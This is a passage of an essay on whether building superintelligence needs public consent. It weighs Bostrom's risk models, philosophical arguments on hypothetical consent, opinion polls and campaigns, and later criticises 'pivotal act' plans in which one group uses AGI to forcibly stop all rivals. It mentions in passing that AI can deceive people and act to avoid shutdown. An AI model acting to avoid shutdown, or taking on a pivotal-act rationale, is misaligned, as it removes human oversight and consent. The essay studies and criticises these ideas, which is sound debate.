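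This is a reasonable defence of the paper, since patients need to know the odds before they can give informed consent, but it doesn't defend anyone who launches superintelligence because the odds look good. Bostrom also told the reader that the process that decides the matter will probably not be the most legitimate one, so the practical question is how people might influence it. He may well be right, but that doesn't make the process legitimate.

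Bostrom also thinks a government moratorium would be more likely to last too long if it came from a broad political movement against AI than if officials adopted it for technical reasons. He may be right about that too, but a patient's refusal counts just as much if she is unlikely to change her mind.

Häggström objects that Bostrom says "not a word about consent", and sees this as a sign of "a shockingly elitist mindset". He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This would be collective authorization rather than the individual consent a patient gives to surgery. It would have all the difficulties of a world vote, but it would at least give the people at risk a part in the decision.

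Häggström also doubts that the model describes what people want. He guesses that most ordinary people, asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He cites no survey for this. Defenders of the model could answer that people are confused about their own interests and would choose differently if they thought it through. Häggström calls this paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he opposes taking a 95% risk of killing everyone to give people much longer lives.

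Other readers pointed out that people want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as good lives for their children, the survival of humanity, and a world they can understand. Some find the idea of living for centuries repellent. Bostrom replied that concern for children is a reason to wait but concern for ageing parents is a reason to hurry, and that AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. These are sensible replies to someone deciding for themselves, but they do not entitle anyone else to make that person's decision.

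### What people would have agreed to

The builders could say that people would agree to the launch if they understood what it offered. This is hypothetical consent, and doctors rely on something like it when they give an unconscious patient a blood transfusion.

The best-known objection comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's 1973 essay *The Original Position*. John Rawls had argued for two principles of justice on the ground that people would choose them if they did not know their own talents or place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He imagines two people who find in the middle of a poker hand that the pack is a card short. One proposes abandoning the hand, and the other refuses because he is about to win. He is not bound by the fact that he would have accepted such a rule before the game. The real argument for abandoning the hand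 is that it is fair, and his imaginary agreement adds nothing to that argument.

In another of Dworkin's examples, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. If a buyer offers him $100 on Wednesday, his willingness to sell on Monday does not oblige him to accept. Dworkin accepts that the transfusion is different, because the unconscious patient would have agreed to it at that time and in those circumstances, and so loses nothing by not being consulted.

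Dworkin's objection implies that when the builders of superintelligence say informed people would agree to the gamble, they are only claiming that it is a good one. They may be right, but they still have to show it. Only someone with money at stake could reject the solution in the poker game, whereas many people who would themselves gain from longer lives reject a gamble on superintelligence.

Daniel Brudney's *Hypothetical consent and moral force* (1991) makes a similar criticism of writers on law and economics, who often defend a legal rule by saying that the people it harms would have accepted it in advance, since they could expect to gain on average. Brudney argues that their appeals to hypothetical consent have no moral force. An argument from average life expectancy has much the same form.

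Two later philosophers have tried to answer Dworkin. Stark (2000) argues in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* that his objection does not apply to theories that use imaginary agreement to justify moral principles. Nobody thinks the duty not to injure others binds only people who have agreed to it, so a theory that justifies this duty does not need their actual agreement. The objection matters where people would normally expect a real agreement to be necessary. That seems to include operating on someone, so Stark's defence offers the builders little help. They could still argue that nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting the launch, but they would then have to return to comparing each person's complaint.

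In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, David Enoch (2017) argues that hypothetical consent sometimes matters in its own right. He compares two unconscious patients who need a transfusion and would benefit equally. One would agree if she were awake. The other is a Christian Scientist who would refuse on religious grounds. Neither has said anything, yet there seems to be more reason to treat the first than the second. The doctor doesn't need to know whether the first patient would agree because she fears death or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. So the fact that she would agree matters apart from her particular reasons for agreeing.

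Enoch explains this by separating two reasons for respecting people's choices. One is that people should be able to live by their deepest commitments, which he calls nonalienation. The other is sovereignty, the right to make the final decision on certain matters. He gives the example of a daughter who refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. Salting his dinner involves none of his deep commitments, but he has the right to decide what he eats. Hypothetical consent can show that an act fits a person's commitments, but acting on it does not respect the person's right to decide, because they have not made a decision.

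Enoch argues that in politics people care a great deal about who decides. A ruler who governs exactly as everyone would wish, but gives them no say, is still a dictator. Enoch concludes that attempts to base political authority on hypothetical consent are "hopeless". A company that launched superintelligence on the ground that people would approve would be in a similar position, and most adults, unlike the unconscious patient, could be asked whether they approve.

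There is also evidence that people are bad at guessing what others would choose. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health, and the people who made decisions for them consistently underestimated how reluctant they were to trade away time. Bostrom uses this to show that old people value staying alive. The study also suggests that even people close to a patient can get an important preference wrong, and AI companies know far less about the people they would be deciding for.

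### Patients who need different operations

Surgeons can choose a different date for each patient, but a launch of superintelligence would affect everyone on the same day. The table applies the paper's formulas to three people with different numbers of years left, assuming that success gives each of them 1,400 years and that the risk falls by 10% a year.

| Person | Years left without AI | Highest risk worth taking if the alternative is never | Highest risk worth taking now instead of waiting |
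|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy child | 70 | 95% | 11% |
| Average person | 40 | 97% | 19% |
| Seriously ill person | 5 | 99.6% | 65% |

On these assumptions, the child and the seriously ill person nearly agree about whether to launch but disagree sharply about when. If the risk today were 40%, the child would do best to wait more than ten years, while the seriously ill person, who probably wouldn't live that long, would do best to launch at once.

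Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict in this way. He thinks that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. Many moral theories give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, and he argues that this is a reason to launch sooner. His argument is a problem for any case for delay that rests on the preferences of healthy people in rich countries.

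But the argument assumes that the worst off would receive the benefits, which the history of medicine gives some reason to doubt. It also concerns what would be good for people, and Bostrom notes that they may not want it. A grandmother might prefer to wait for her grandchildren's sake. Two people of the same age and health can also differ in how much risk they are willing to take. Doctors handle such differences by asking each patient. A planner who chooses one date for everyone has to favour some people over others, and an average life expectancy does not show which people those are.

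### When the stakes are large enough

The builders could accept that launching without consent infringes people's rights but argue that the stakes justify it. Many philosophers who believe in rights think an emergency can override them. On this view, called threshold deontology, it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save two, but perhaps not to save a million. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have better results, and the threshold is the point at which the results become important enough to permit them.

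In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), the philosopher Michael Moore discusses the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's complaint that such thresholds are arbitrary and that people add them to the theory only to escape embarrassing examples. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, killing one person to save 999 is wrong, but killing one to save 1,000 is permissible. This is odd, but many useful distinctions have blurred edges. Someone can be sure that saving a million lives would justify killing one person, and that saving two would not, without knowing exactly where the threshold is.

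Eight billion lives would be above almost any threshold for overriding rights. But the builders' reasoning would also permit things that hardly anyone accepts. Heart disease and strokes kill nearly 20 million people a year, yet researchers may not force 1,000 people into a dangerous trial, even if the expected number of lives saved is enormous. People usually invoke the threshold to prevent a sudden disaster, whereas people have always died of disease and old age. This does not make those deaths less bad, but if they were enough to suspend rights, people would never have had any.

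Emergencies also excuse only what is necessary. A fire crew may break down a stranger's door to reach a child, but not if the owner is there with the key. The stakes might therefore justify going ahead when a few people refuse, since unanimity is impossible, but not going ahead without asking anyone, unless there is no time to ask. Because extinction is one of the possible results, the stakes are also a reason not to launch. Anyone who believes that rights give way to large enough stakes has to compare the danger of acting with the danger of waiting, which leaves the builders relying once more on their own estimates.

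### Deaths caused by waiting

Seeking consent takes time. If a year's delay means that 62 million people die whom superintelligence would have saved, anyone who requires consent has to explain why obtaining it justifies those deaths.

The simplest reply is that the delay may save more lives than it loses. One percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many people as die in 15 months. So, counting only people now alive, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 of a percentage point. Safety researchers might well achieve that in a year if the risk is 10% or more, but probably not if it is already below 1%, and then the deaths caused by waiting become hard to ignore.

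The other reply is that killing people is worse than failing to save them. A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, will not accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* explains that consequentialists generally think everyone has reason to bring about good states of affairs, whether or not they do so through their own actions. Most other people see a difference. Philippa Foot imagined rescuers hurrying to save five people, whom they can reach only by driving over someone trapped on the road. Almost everyone thinks the rescuers must stop, though five will die instead of one. A company whose system killed everyone would be like rescuers who drove on, while a company that waited would only have failed to save people.

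Bostrom relied on a similar distinction. A reader observed that his simple model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a plan to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for centuries. Bostrom answered that the plan would leave people with very unequal lives, and that killing people may differ from allowing technological progress to continue. The second point may help defend a government that merely permits AI development, but it is a weaker defense for the company that builds the system.

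The line between killing and letting die isn't always clear. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses the philosopher Jeff McMahan's example of a financial adviser who wrongly believes his client wants to donate enough money to save someone's life. The adviser is on his way to make the donation when the client calls to stop him. It is hard to say whether the client has killed someone or only declined to help. A ban on superintelligence raises the same problem. A company that holds back its own system is declining to help, but a government that stops a willing company from treating willing patients is blocking someone else's rescue. So the deaths caused by waiting probably count for more against a ban than against a company's own decision to pause.

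Foot's example also differs from superintelligence in a way that favours Bostrom, because the person on the road gains nothing from the rescue, whereas the people whom a launch endangers are largely the people it might save. This makes the launch more like surgery than like running someone over. But surgeons have to ask for consent, partly because surgery, too, could kill the person it is meant to save.

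Asking for consent need not add much delay. On Bostrom's account, some time will pass before anyone builds superintelligence, and in many of his models the best plan then includes a pause of months or years before deployment. Governments could consult people during both periods while safety research continued. Consultation would add delay mainly if people said no.

A refusal by the majority would also differ from a patient's refusal, because it would deny the operation to others who want it. Someone with a fatal illness could fairly complain of being outvoted by people with decades to live. But the sick person needs a cure, and less capable AI or ordinary medical research might find one. Bostrom thinks that if people became confident that medicine would slow ageing by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer superintelligence, since most people now alive could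 still expect to see it.

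## What people say when they are asked

Häggström guessed that ordinary people would find a gamble on superintelligence absurd, but he cited no survey. Pollsters have asked thousands of people, most of them American, whether anyone should build it, how fast and on what conditions.

The most detailed survey came from an interested party. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, commissioned the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette to question 2,000 US adults in September and October 2025. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. It added that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. The firm then asked how such AI should be developed:

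- 30% said never.
- 34% said only after somebody had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe.
- 16% said through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.
- The firm classed another 16% as ambiguous.

In September 2026 the same firm asked 1,000 registered US voters a blunter question. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, and that 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Some of the 58% might accept superintelligence once it was safe, or if somebody other than a company built it, so the result doesn't show that opposition has nearly doubled from 30%.

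### Slower or stopped

Pollsters with no stake in the outcome have mostly asked about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago. Quinnipiac University in Connecticut published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) on 30 September. News organisations have paid for similar polls. YouGov (2026) ran one for The Economist, and *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports one for Fox News. All the respondents in the table were American.

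| Pollster | Date | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| YouGov | May–June 2026 | Adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 65% too quickly, 1% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Adults | Which of four options comes closest to what US AI companies should do? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
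| Fox News | December 2025 | Registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
| Bryson Gillette | September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | Do you support an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe? | 64% support |

Few Americans in these surveys want AI development to speed up, but support for stopping it varies. Nearly two thirds supported a pause when asked only whether they supported or opposed one, but only 30% chose to stop when they could choose to slow down instead. The surveys were a year apart and their wording differed in other ways, so the options offered may not explain the whole gap. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow development, not stop it. In the same month, however, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back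 Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

Other results suggest that people agree easily with whatever sounds prudent. In the 2025 survey, the three most popular approaches included regulating AI like pharmaceuticals and regulating it like software, although a drug needs approval before anyone can sell it and most software does not. In the same survey, 23% of respondents called potential human extinction a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some may have thought extinction too unlikely to matter, but others probably misread the scale and meant that extinction would be bad.

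Campaigners have also claimed more than the survey found. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The figure seems to come from the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible". The other 95% include about 11% who would let companies build superhuman AI in the normal course of business, and the 16% whom the firm classed as ambiguous. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), the institute's own summary, called the results a "clear mandate" for caution, though a mandate normally comes from a vote that people know will count.

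### Outside the United States

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that nobody building these systems had been "asking humanity if this is OK". He said the institute had asked, and people found it unacceptable. Its survey covered 2,000 people in a country with about 4% of the world's population, and half of them would have accepted superhuman AI either as things stood or once it was safe.

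Opinion about AI varies widely between countries. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center, which is independent of AI companies and campaigns, asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned. About half of adults in the United States, Brazil and Australia were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea. This difference is a good reason not to assume that American answers represent world opinion. However, Pew did not ask about superintelligence, and South Koreans might accept AI in daily life but still object to a machine that outperforms all humans.

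People can also object to how little say they have, whatever they think of the technology. A 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*.

### Knowledge and use

Bryson Gillette tested whether people object because they don't understand AI, as builders might argue. It asked respondents what AI could already do and sorted them by how many of 16 answers they got right. Among the high scorers, 79% thought potential extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the low scorers. High scorers also worried more about every other risk listed.

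This is weaker evidence against the builders than it looks, because the test's scoring partly built in the result. Respondents were marked correct for saying that AI can already deceive humans and can act to avoid being shut down. Both are true, but someone who just distrusted AI could have guessed them. The pattern was different when respondents rated their own knowledge. Of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people who worked in AI or machine learning. These groups may know more or have more to gain. Low scorers on the test also supported unrestricted development more than average, at 39%, so enthusiasm for AI is no better a sign of understanding than fear of it.

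Answers about AI are fairly stable. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,241 Americans twice, about four months apart. The correlation between people's two answers about AI's expected effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation was 0.66 for how often they used AI, which is a factual question. People were therefore not choosing answers at random. But opinion on a more immediate question changed quickly, with opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rising from 49% to 61% over the same period.

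The Annenberg survey also shows that heavy use of AI does not always mean approval of it. In the summer of 2026, 29% of heavy users expected AI's impact on the United States to be positive and 29% expected it to be negative. People who had not used it in the past month were much more pessimistic, with 9% expecting a positive impact and 54% a negative one. But 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Gallup (2026) likewise reports that Gen Z adults have become more negative about AI even as they have adopted it.

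People can use AI and still want limits on it, just as a fisherman can catch as much as the rules allow and still want stricter quotas. A fisherman who held back alone would save few fish, and someone who cancelled a chatbot subscription would lose a useful tool and hardly slow the companies down. Defenders of AI companies sometimes argue that people's use of AI shows what they want more honestly than their answers do, but it doesn't show that they oppose limits.

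### After days of study

Informing people and then asking them is a better way to learn what informed people would think. James Fishkin of Stanford University designed the deliberative poll for this purpose. Organisers survey a random sample of people, let them discuss the subject in small groups and put questions to experts, then survey them again. Comparing their answers with those of a control group shows how much the discussion changed their views.

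Deliberation tends to make people more favourable to ordinary uses of AI. Arnesen, Tai and Serban note in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that earlier research found this effect, and they examine how it differs between groups in a poll with participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Stanford ran that poll with Meta, which builds AI and had an interest in the result. But participants in another deliberative poll, on using AI in refugee placement, a welfare-to-work programme and parole, also became more supportive after learning about the cases.

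Other exercises have asked people to discuss rules for AI. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how Stanford gathered 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado in October 2025 to discuss a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people. A month later, 40 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland met as a citizens' assembly. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents their 20 proposals. The center summarises the report's message as a demand that AI remain a "good servant" and not become a master of people's decisions.

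The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, runs Global Dialogues, in which around 1,000 people from about 70 countries answer questions online. Participants vote on one another's answers but don't spend days studying a subject.

None of these exercises covered whether anyone should build superintelligence. Someone who learns how an algorithm places refugees may reasonably come to trust it because officials can check and overrule its decisions, but the same person might not come to trust a system that nobody could overrule. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, want a worldwide citizens' assembly to consider how fast frontier AI should advance, and Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI* campaigns for citizens' deliberation in international AI governance. Until somebody holds such an assembly, nobody knows whether learning more about superintelligence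 makes people keener on it or more afraid of it.

### The statement of October 2025

The institute released its survey three days before its public statement on superintelligence, which appeared on 22 October 2025 with more than 800 signatories, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The statement's conditions for lifting a ban on superintelligence are scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in.

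The second condition matters because scientists' agreement would be enough if safety were the only concern. By asking for both, the signatories accept that the public might refuse even a perfectly safe superintelligence, perhaps because people would not want to live in the world it would create.

The signatories come from across American politics and beyond it. Hardin's list includes Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. Other signatories include Prince Harry, former Irish president Mary Robinson, papal adviser Paolo Benanti and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

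The Future of Life Institute has published two different counts of signatures for its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement's site gives 71,390, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō. The institute's list of open letters gives 134,015, which is probably the more recent count. Even the larger figure is fewer than two people in every 100,000 worldwide.

Critics objected to the conditions. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, thought the statement was too vague to turn into policy. He also argued that nobody could show superintelligence was safe without building it somewhere, so a worldwide ban might leave a single body as the only one allowed to try building it.

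Supporters have an answer to the complaint about vagueness. The institute says that the statement aims to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, and a short text can do that without defining every term. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), an essay by one signatory, explains that "safe" should mean a risk of extinction or loss of control that is far lower than it is now, though not necessarily zero. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said that the statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description understates the text, which explicitly calls for a "prohibition".

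Ball's other objection is harder to answer. Researchers can test a new drug on a few volunteers, but a superintelligence that escaped during a test would endanger everyone. Scientists might reach agreement by studying weaker systems and working out the theory, though some would doubt that the results would apply to a superintelligence. The statement doesn't specify who could do the final testing, which the public would need to know if asked for its buy-in.

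### Campaigns of refusal

Some campaigners have since adopted the language of consent. In October 2025, a petition called *We Did Not Consent* demanded that companies halt work on AGI until humanity agrees, and that governments hold citizen juries and "referendum-style processes". The website *Do not accept*, from 2026, imitates the terms of service that people click through without reading. Each clause begins "You accept that" and is followed by the reply "You don't have to accept this."

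The format is apt, since nobody has offered the public any terms. But in one clause, readers accept that AI "will very likely kill everyone". The clause cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. That is alarming, but it doesn't support "very likely", and a campaign that accuses companies of acting without informed consent should describe the evidence accurately.

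Ekō's *Say No To Reckless AI* (2026) promises supporters that a million signatures would give it "a powerful public mandate". The declaration it asks them to sign repeats the two conditions of the 2025 statement. A million signatories would be about one in 8,000 of the world's population, and they would be self-selected. Peace Magazine's *The Magic Elixer of Democracy* describes a small group that had begun to discuss AI's existential risks and realised that interested volunteers could not speak for the will of the people, so it would need a proper sample.

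Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, another 2026 campaign, calls for a global slowdown through international agreements. It advertises the backing of online creators with more than 300 million subscribers, but subscribing to a channel about science experiments does not show support for a treaty, just as using ChatGPT does not show support for superintelligence.

People who sign the same text may also want opposite things. In November 2026, as Anthropic sold its shares to the public, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of trying to amass power "in the name of the greater good". The signers included Nate Soares, who wants the world to stop building superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who helped start a movement to build AI faster. They agree on little besides Anthropic, so their signatures are weak evidence of what either would permit.

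### Whether people would agree

Answering a poll neither gives nor refuses permission. Respondents know that nothing will happen because of what they say, and many have thought about the subject for only a few minutes. They might answer differently if their answers decided the matter.

This weakens the case for treating the polls as a veto, but it doesn't help the builders much. If the builders need permission, people must have given it, even if opponents can't prove that anyone has refused. The polls matter mainly as evidence about hypothetical consent.

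A majority that opposes building might still agree to it if better informed. Builders who claim this have to say what people have missed and give some evidence that learning it would change their minds. Their best evidence is the deliberative polls, but those concern much more modest uses of AI. Pointing to the benefits may not be enough, because many people already see them. In the 2025 survey, 58% agreed that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, yet 64% said it should not be developed until it was safe, or should never be developed.

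People may want a human involved in decisions even when AI performs better. A Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans who should read their medical scans if AI had proved more accurate than a human. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted a human involved as well. Those who wanted a human involved may have doubted that AI would be more accurate, or they may care about who makes decisions as well as how good the decisions are.

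The builders' claim is most plausible if somebody first makes superintelligence safe. Among American adults, 34% would accept superhuman AI on that condition, and another 16% would let companies go ahead anyway. Together they make up half of adults, even without counting those whose answers were ambiguous. So a majority might well agree to a safe superintelligence, though 30% said they would never accept it.

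Bostrom's models cover a different proposal, a launch that could go ahead despite a substantial chance of killing everyone. No one in these surveys was asked what chance of death they would accept in return for a much longer life. The 34% who wanted confirmation of safety first would probably not accept that gamble, and a builder who counted on their hypothetical consent would have to ignore the condition they gave.

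## Whether taking responsibility gives permission to act for humanity

Some people who want to act without humanity's consent argue that a catastrophe is coming, that nobody with the right to stop it is doing so, and that whoever is able to stop it must, just as a swimmer who sees a child drowning must help without waiting to be asked. They don't claim that anyone has consented, or would if asked.

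People in AI safety call this attitude heroic responsibility. It means you are answerable for an outcome whatever your role, even after you hand the problem to someone else.

### A lesson for Hermione

The phrase comes from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel using J. K. Rowling's characters that Eliezer Yudkowsky published free online between 2010 and 2015. Hermione Granger has been protecting other girls from bullies. Harry tells her that reporting the bullies to Professor McGonagall, the deputy headmistress, would not finish her job, and that if McGonagall then failed to protect the girls, it would still be Hermione's fault. He says that following the school rules is no excuse, and that "even trying your best isn't an excuse".

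Harry is talking about excuses for failure. A nurse who gives the prescribed dose, sees the patient getting worse and goes home because her shift is over has followed the rules, but most people would still think less of her. She should have gone back to the doctor, and then to another doctor. That doesn't mean she could have written her own prescription. Someone can believe that obeying the rules never excuses failure and still reject breaking them in order to succeed. But Harry also tells Hermione to get the job done no matter what, which a reader could easily take as permission to break the rules.

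Early critics on LessWrong saw this danger. One pointed out that the hero has to assume nobody else will do their job properly, and thought people who lived this way would get in each other's way and burn out within a year. Another compared the hero to a passenger who takes the controls of an aeroplane in a storm without asking whether there is a pilot.

Yudkowsky had applied a similar attitude to AI since well before the novel. In 2000 he co-founded the non-profit that is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, the computer engineer Wei Dai writes that Yudkowsky's lasting effects on the field include the belief that "Plan A" is to race to build a friendly AI before somebody builds an unfriendly one. Dai says he argued against this plan from the beginning, and that Yudkowsky is now trying hard to change it.

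Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI and had helped DeepMind find funding when few people took AGI seriously. But Altman was describing the effect of Yudkowsky's interest in AI generally and did not mention heroic responsibility.

It also drew in people who never ran anything. One former volunteer recalled spending years recruiting for a secret research programme without knowing the most basic facts about it. The volunteer wanted to help save the world and took cues from a colleague, who took hers from Yudkowsky. The volunteer felt responsible for the outcome but left the judgement to somebody else, which is roughly the opposite of what Harry taught Hermione.

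### From a coming catastrophe to a permission

When people use heroic responsibility to defend acting for everyone, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A catastrophe from AI is likely unless somebody prevents it.
2. No legitimate body is preventing it.
3. This group can prevent it.
4. So this group may act without being asked.

In ordinary speech, "responsible" can mean answerable for something or in charge of it. A head teacher is both, but someone who decides to take responsibility for the world has only made themselves answerable. The conclusion could therefore mean that the group has a duty to try, permission to override people who object, or authority over them.

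Suppose an engineer discovers one night that the dam above a town is about to fail, and the water authority doesn't answer its phone. She has a duty to try to save the town, so she should keep phoning, wake the neighbours and drive to the police station. The three premises establish this duty, and she doesn't need anyone's consent to do these things because they don't infringe anyone's rights. The equivalent actions for AI are doing safety research, warning the public, lobbying governments and refusing to build something dangerous.

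She could also open the sluice gates, which would relieve the dam but flood a farm whose owner tells her not to. She may have permission to override him, but that depends on facts that the three premises leave out, such as how likely the plan is to work, how much worse a flooded town is than a flooded farm, and whether there is time to find a less harmful way. If opening the gates had an even chance of bursting the dam, she could be right about the danger, the absent officials and her own ability to help, and still lack permission to open them.

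Authority is the right to make decisions that other people have a duty to obey. Saving the town would not entitle the engineer to run the valley's water supply the following spring. The three premises don't support a claim to authority, which has to come from something like an election, an appointment or a law. The premises could also be true of several groups at once. Two engineers with opposite plans can both have a duty to try, but they can't both have authority over the same decision, so responsibility can't be what gives someone authority.

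The premises are also harder to apply to AI companies, because the engineer found the dam failing, whereas the companies are building the thing that they say could cause the catastrophe. They usually defend this by saying that others would build it anyway. Ben Pace, an administrator of LessWrong, rejects this kind of defence in his profile on the site, writing that it is wrong to directly cause the end of the world, even for someone fatalistic about what will happen.

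The premise about legitimate bodies is ambiguous. "Nobody is preventing it" could mean that governments have not considered the matter, or that they have considered it and decided not to intervene. If they decided not to intervene, a group that steps in is overruling their decision. A company that lobbied against regulation could hardly cite the lack of regulation as its reason for taking charge.

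Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", and that it is deeply unclear whether its social, political and technological systems are mature enough to wield it. He may well be right, but his own company is helping to hand over that power, and an AI company is one of the systems whose maturity is in doubt. If nobody is mature enough for this power, that is at least as good a reason to withhold it as to ensure that the most careful people get it first.

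Dai also argues that making AI safe involves hard philosophical problems, yet he knows of only one professional philosopher on the staff of any AI company, Amanda Askell of Anthropic. He compares this to building a fusion reactor with engineers and no physicists. He thinks a shortage of competent people is a sign that civilisation isn't ready for the change, and that it doesn't entitle the people who happen to be working on the problem to rely on their own philosophical beliefs.

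The premises can also stop being true after people have acted on them. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, imagines himself in their place. He likes to think that he would have resigned, as Joseph Rotblat did, once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb. Or he might have signed Leo Szilard's July 1945 petition, which asked the United States to offer Japan public terms of surrender before using the bomb. He says he doesn't know what he would have done. Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed, which suggests that people who take on a task because of an emergency don't reliably stop when the emergency ends.

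### Leaving no fingerprints

Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, gave the most careful defence of a small group acting for everyone in his October 2022 post *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*. He had been telling people that somebody would probably need to carry out a pivotal act, a single large action that a small group takes to end the danger of AI catastrophe. They objected that a small subset of humanity should not have so much control over everyone's future. Some raised the same objection to any attempt to build a safe AGI.

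Soares agrees that a healthy and competent worldwide collaboration should be managing the arrival of AGI. Since there isn't one, he writes, the task "falls to whoever happens to find themselves at ground zero". He also doubts that a committee would do it well, given how committees perform now. But he thinks it morally imperative that whoever takes on the task not decide how the future goes. They should end the immediate danger, then pass every lasting decision to some process that leaves room for moral growth. He argues that it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had permanently fixed their morals in place 2,000 years ago, and that it would be a similar tragedy if a company, a nation or a majority of everyone alive did the same with today's morals.

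He offers several reasons to trust the group. People have a good record of solving hard problems when they have time, and there would be time once nobody could destroy the world. Any group skilled enough to survive the creation of AGI would have to be very competent and sane, and he thinks such people are more likely to want to give power away. The serious researchers he knows already take equality and moral humility for granted, and think it shouldn't matter who does the job if it is done properly.

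In terms of the dam, Soares argues for a duty to try, assumes a permission to override, and renounces authority over what comes afterwards. The renunciation is sincere and important, and it separates him from anyone who wants to rule, but it is less complete than it sounds. A group that ended the danger would have to stop everyone else from building AGI until the new process was ready, and during that time it would be governing the most important question in the world. It would also shape the result by choosing the process, including who takes part and how they settle disagreements.

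Keeping the future open is itself a choice that some people would reject. A reader who largely agreed with Soares raised the case of people who care most about preventing suffering. A future that can develop in any direction could include torture. This reader most dreaded being offered a button that would end all suffering but also impose the reader's own opinions about the good life on everyone forever.

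Soares's reasons for trusting the group also come from inside it. He describes the good values of people he knows, and nobody outside the circle could check his description before the group acted or correct it afterwards. The Roman republic is a better precedent than the one he uses. In an emergency, it gave one man nearly unlimited power as dictator, but a consul appointed him, and his term lasted six months at most. The system depended more on these limits than on the men's character, and it failed when Sulla and then Caesar held the office without such limits. Soares's group would have no one to appoint it and no fixed term.

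### Critch's objections

Six months before Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued on LessWrong that merely intending a pivotal act does harm. He objected to the belief that the best way to reduce the danger is for one team to build a safe AGI and use it to forcibly shut down every other AGI project, even without violence.

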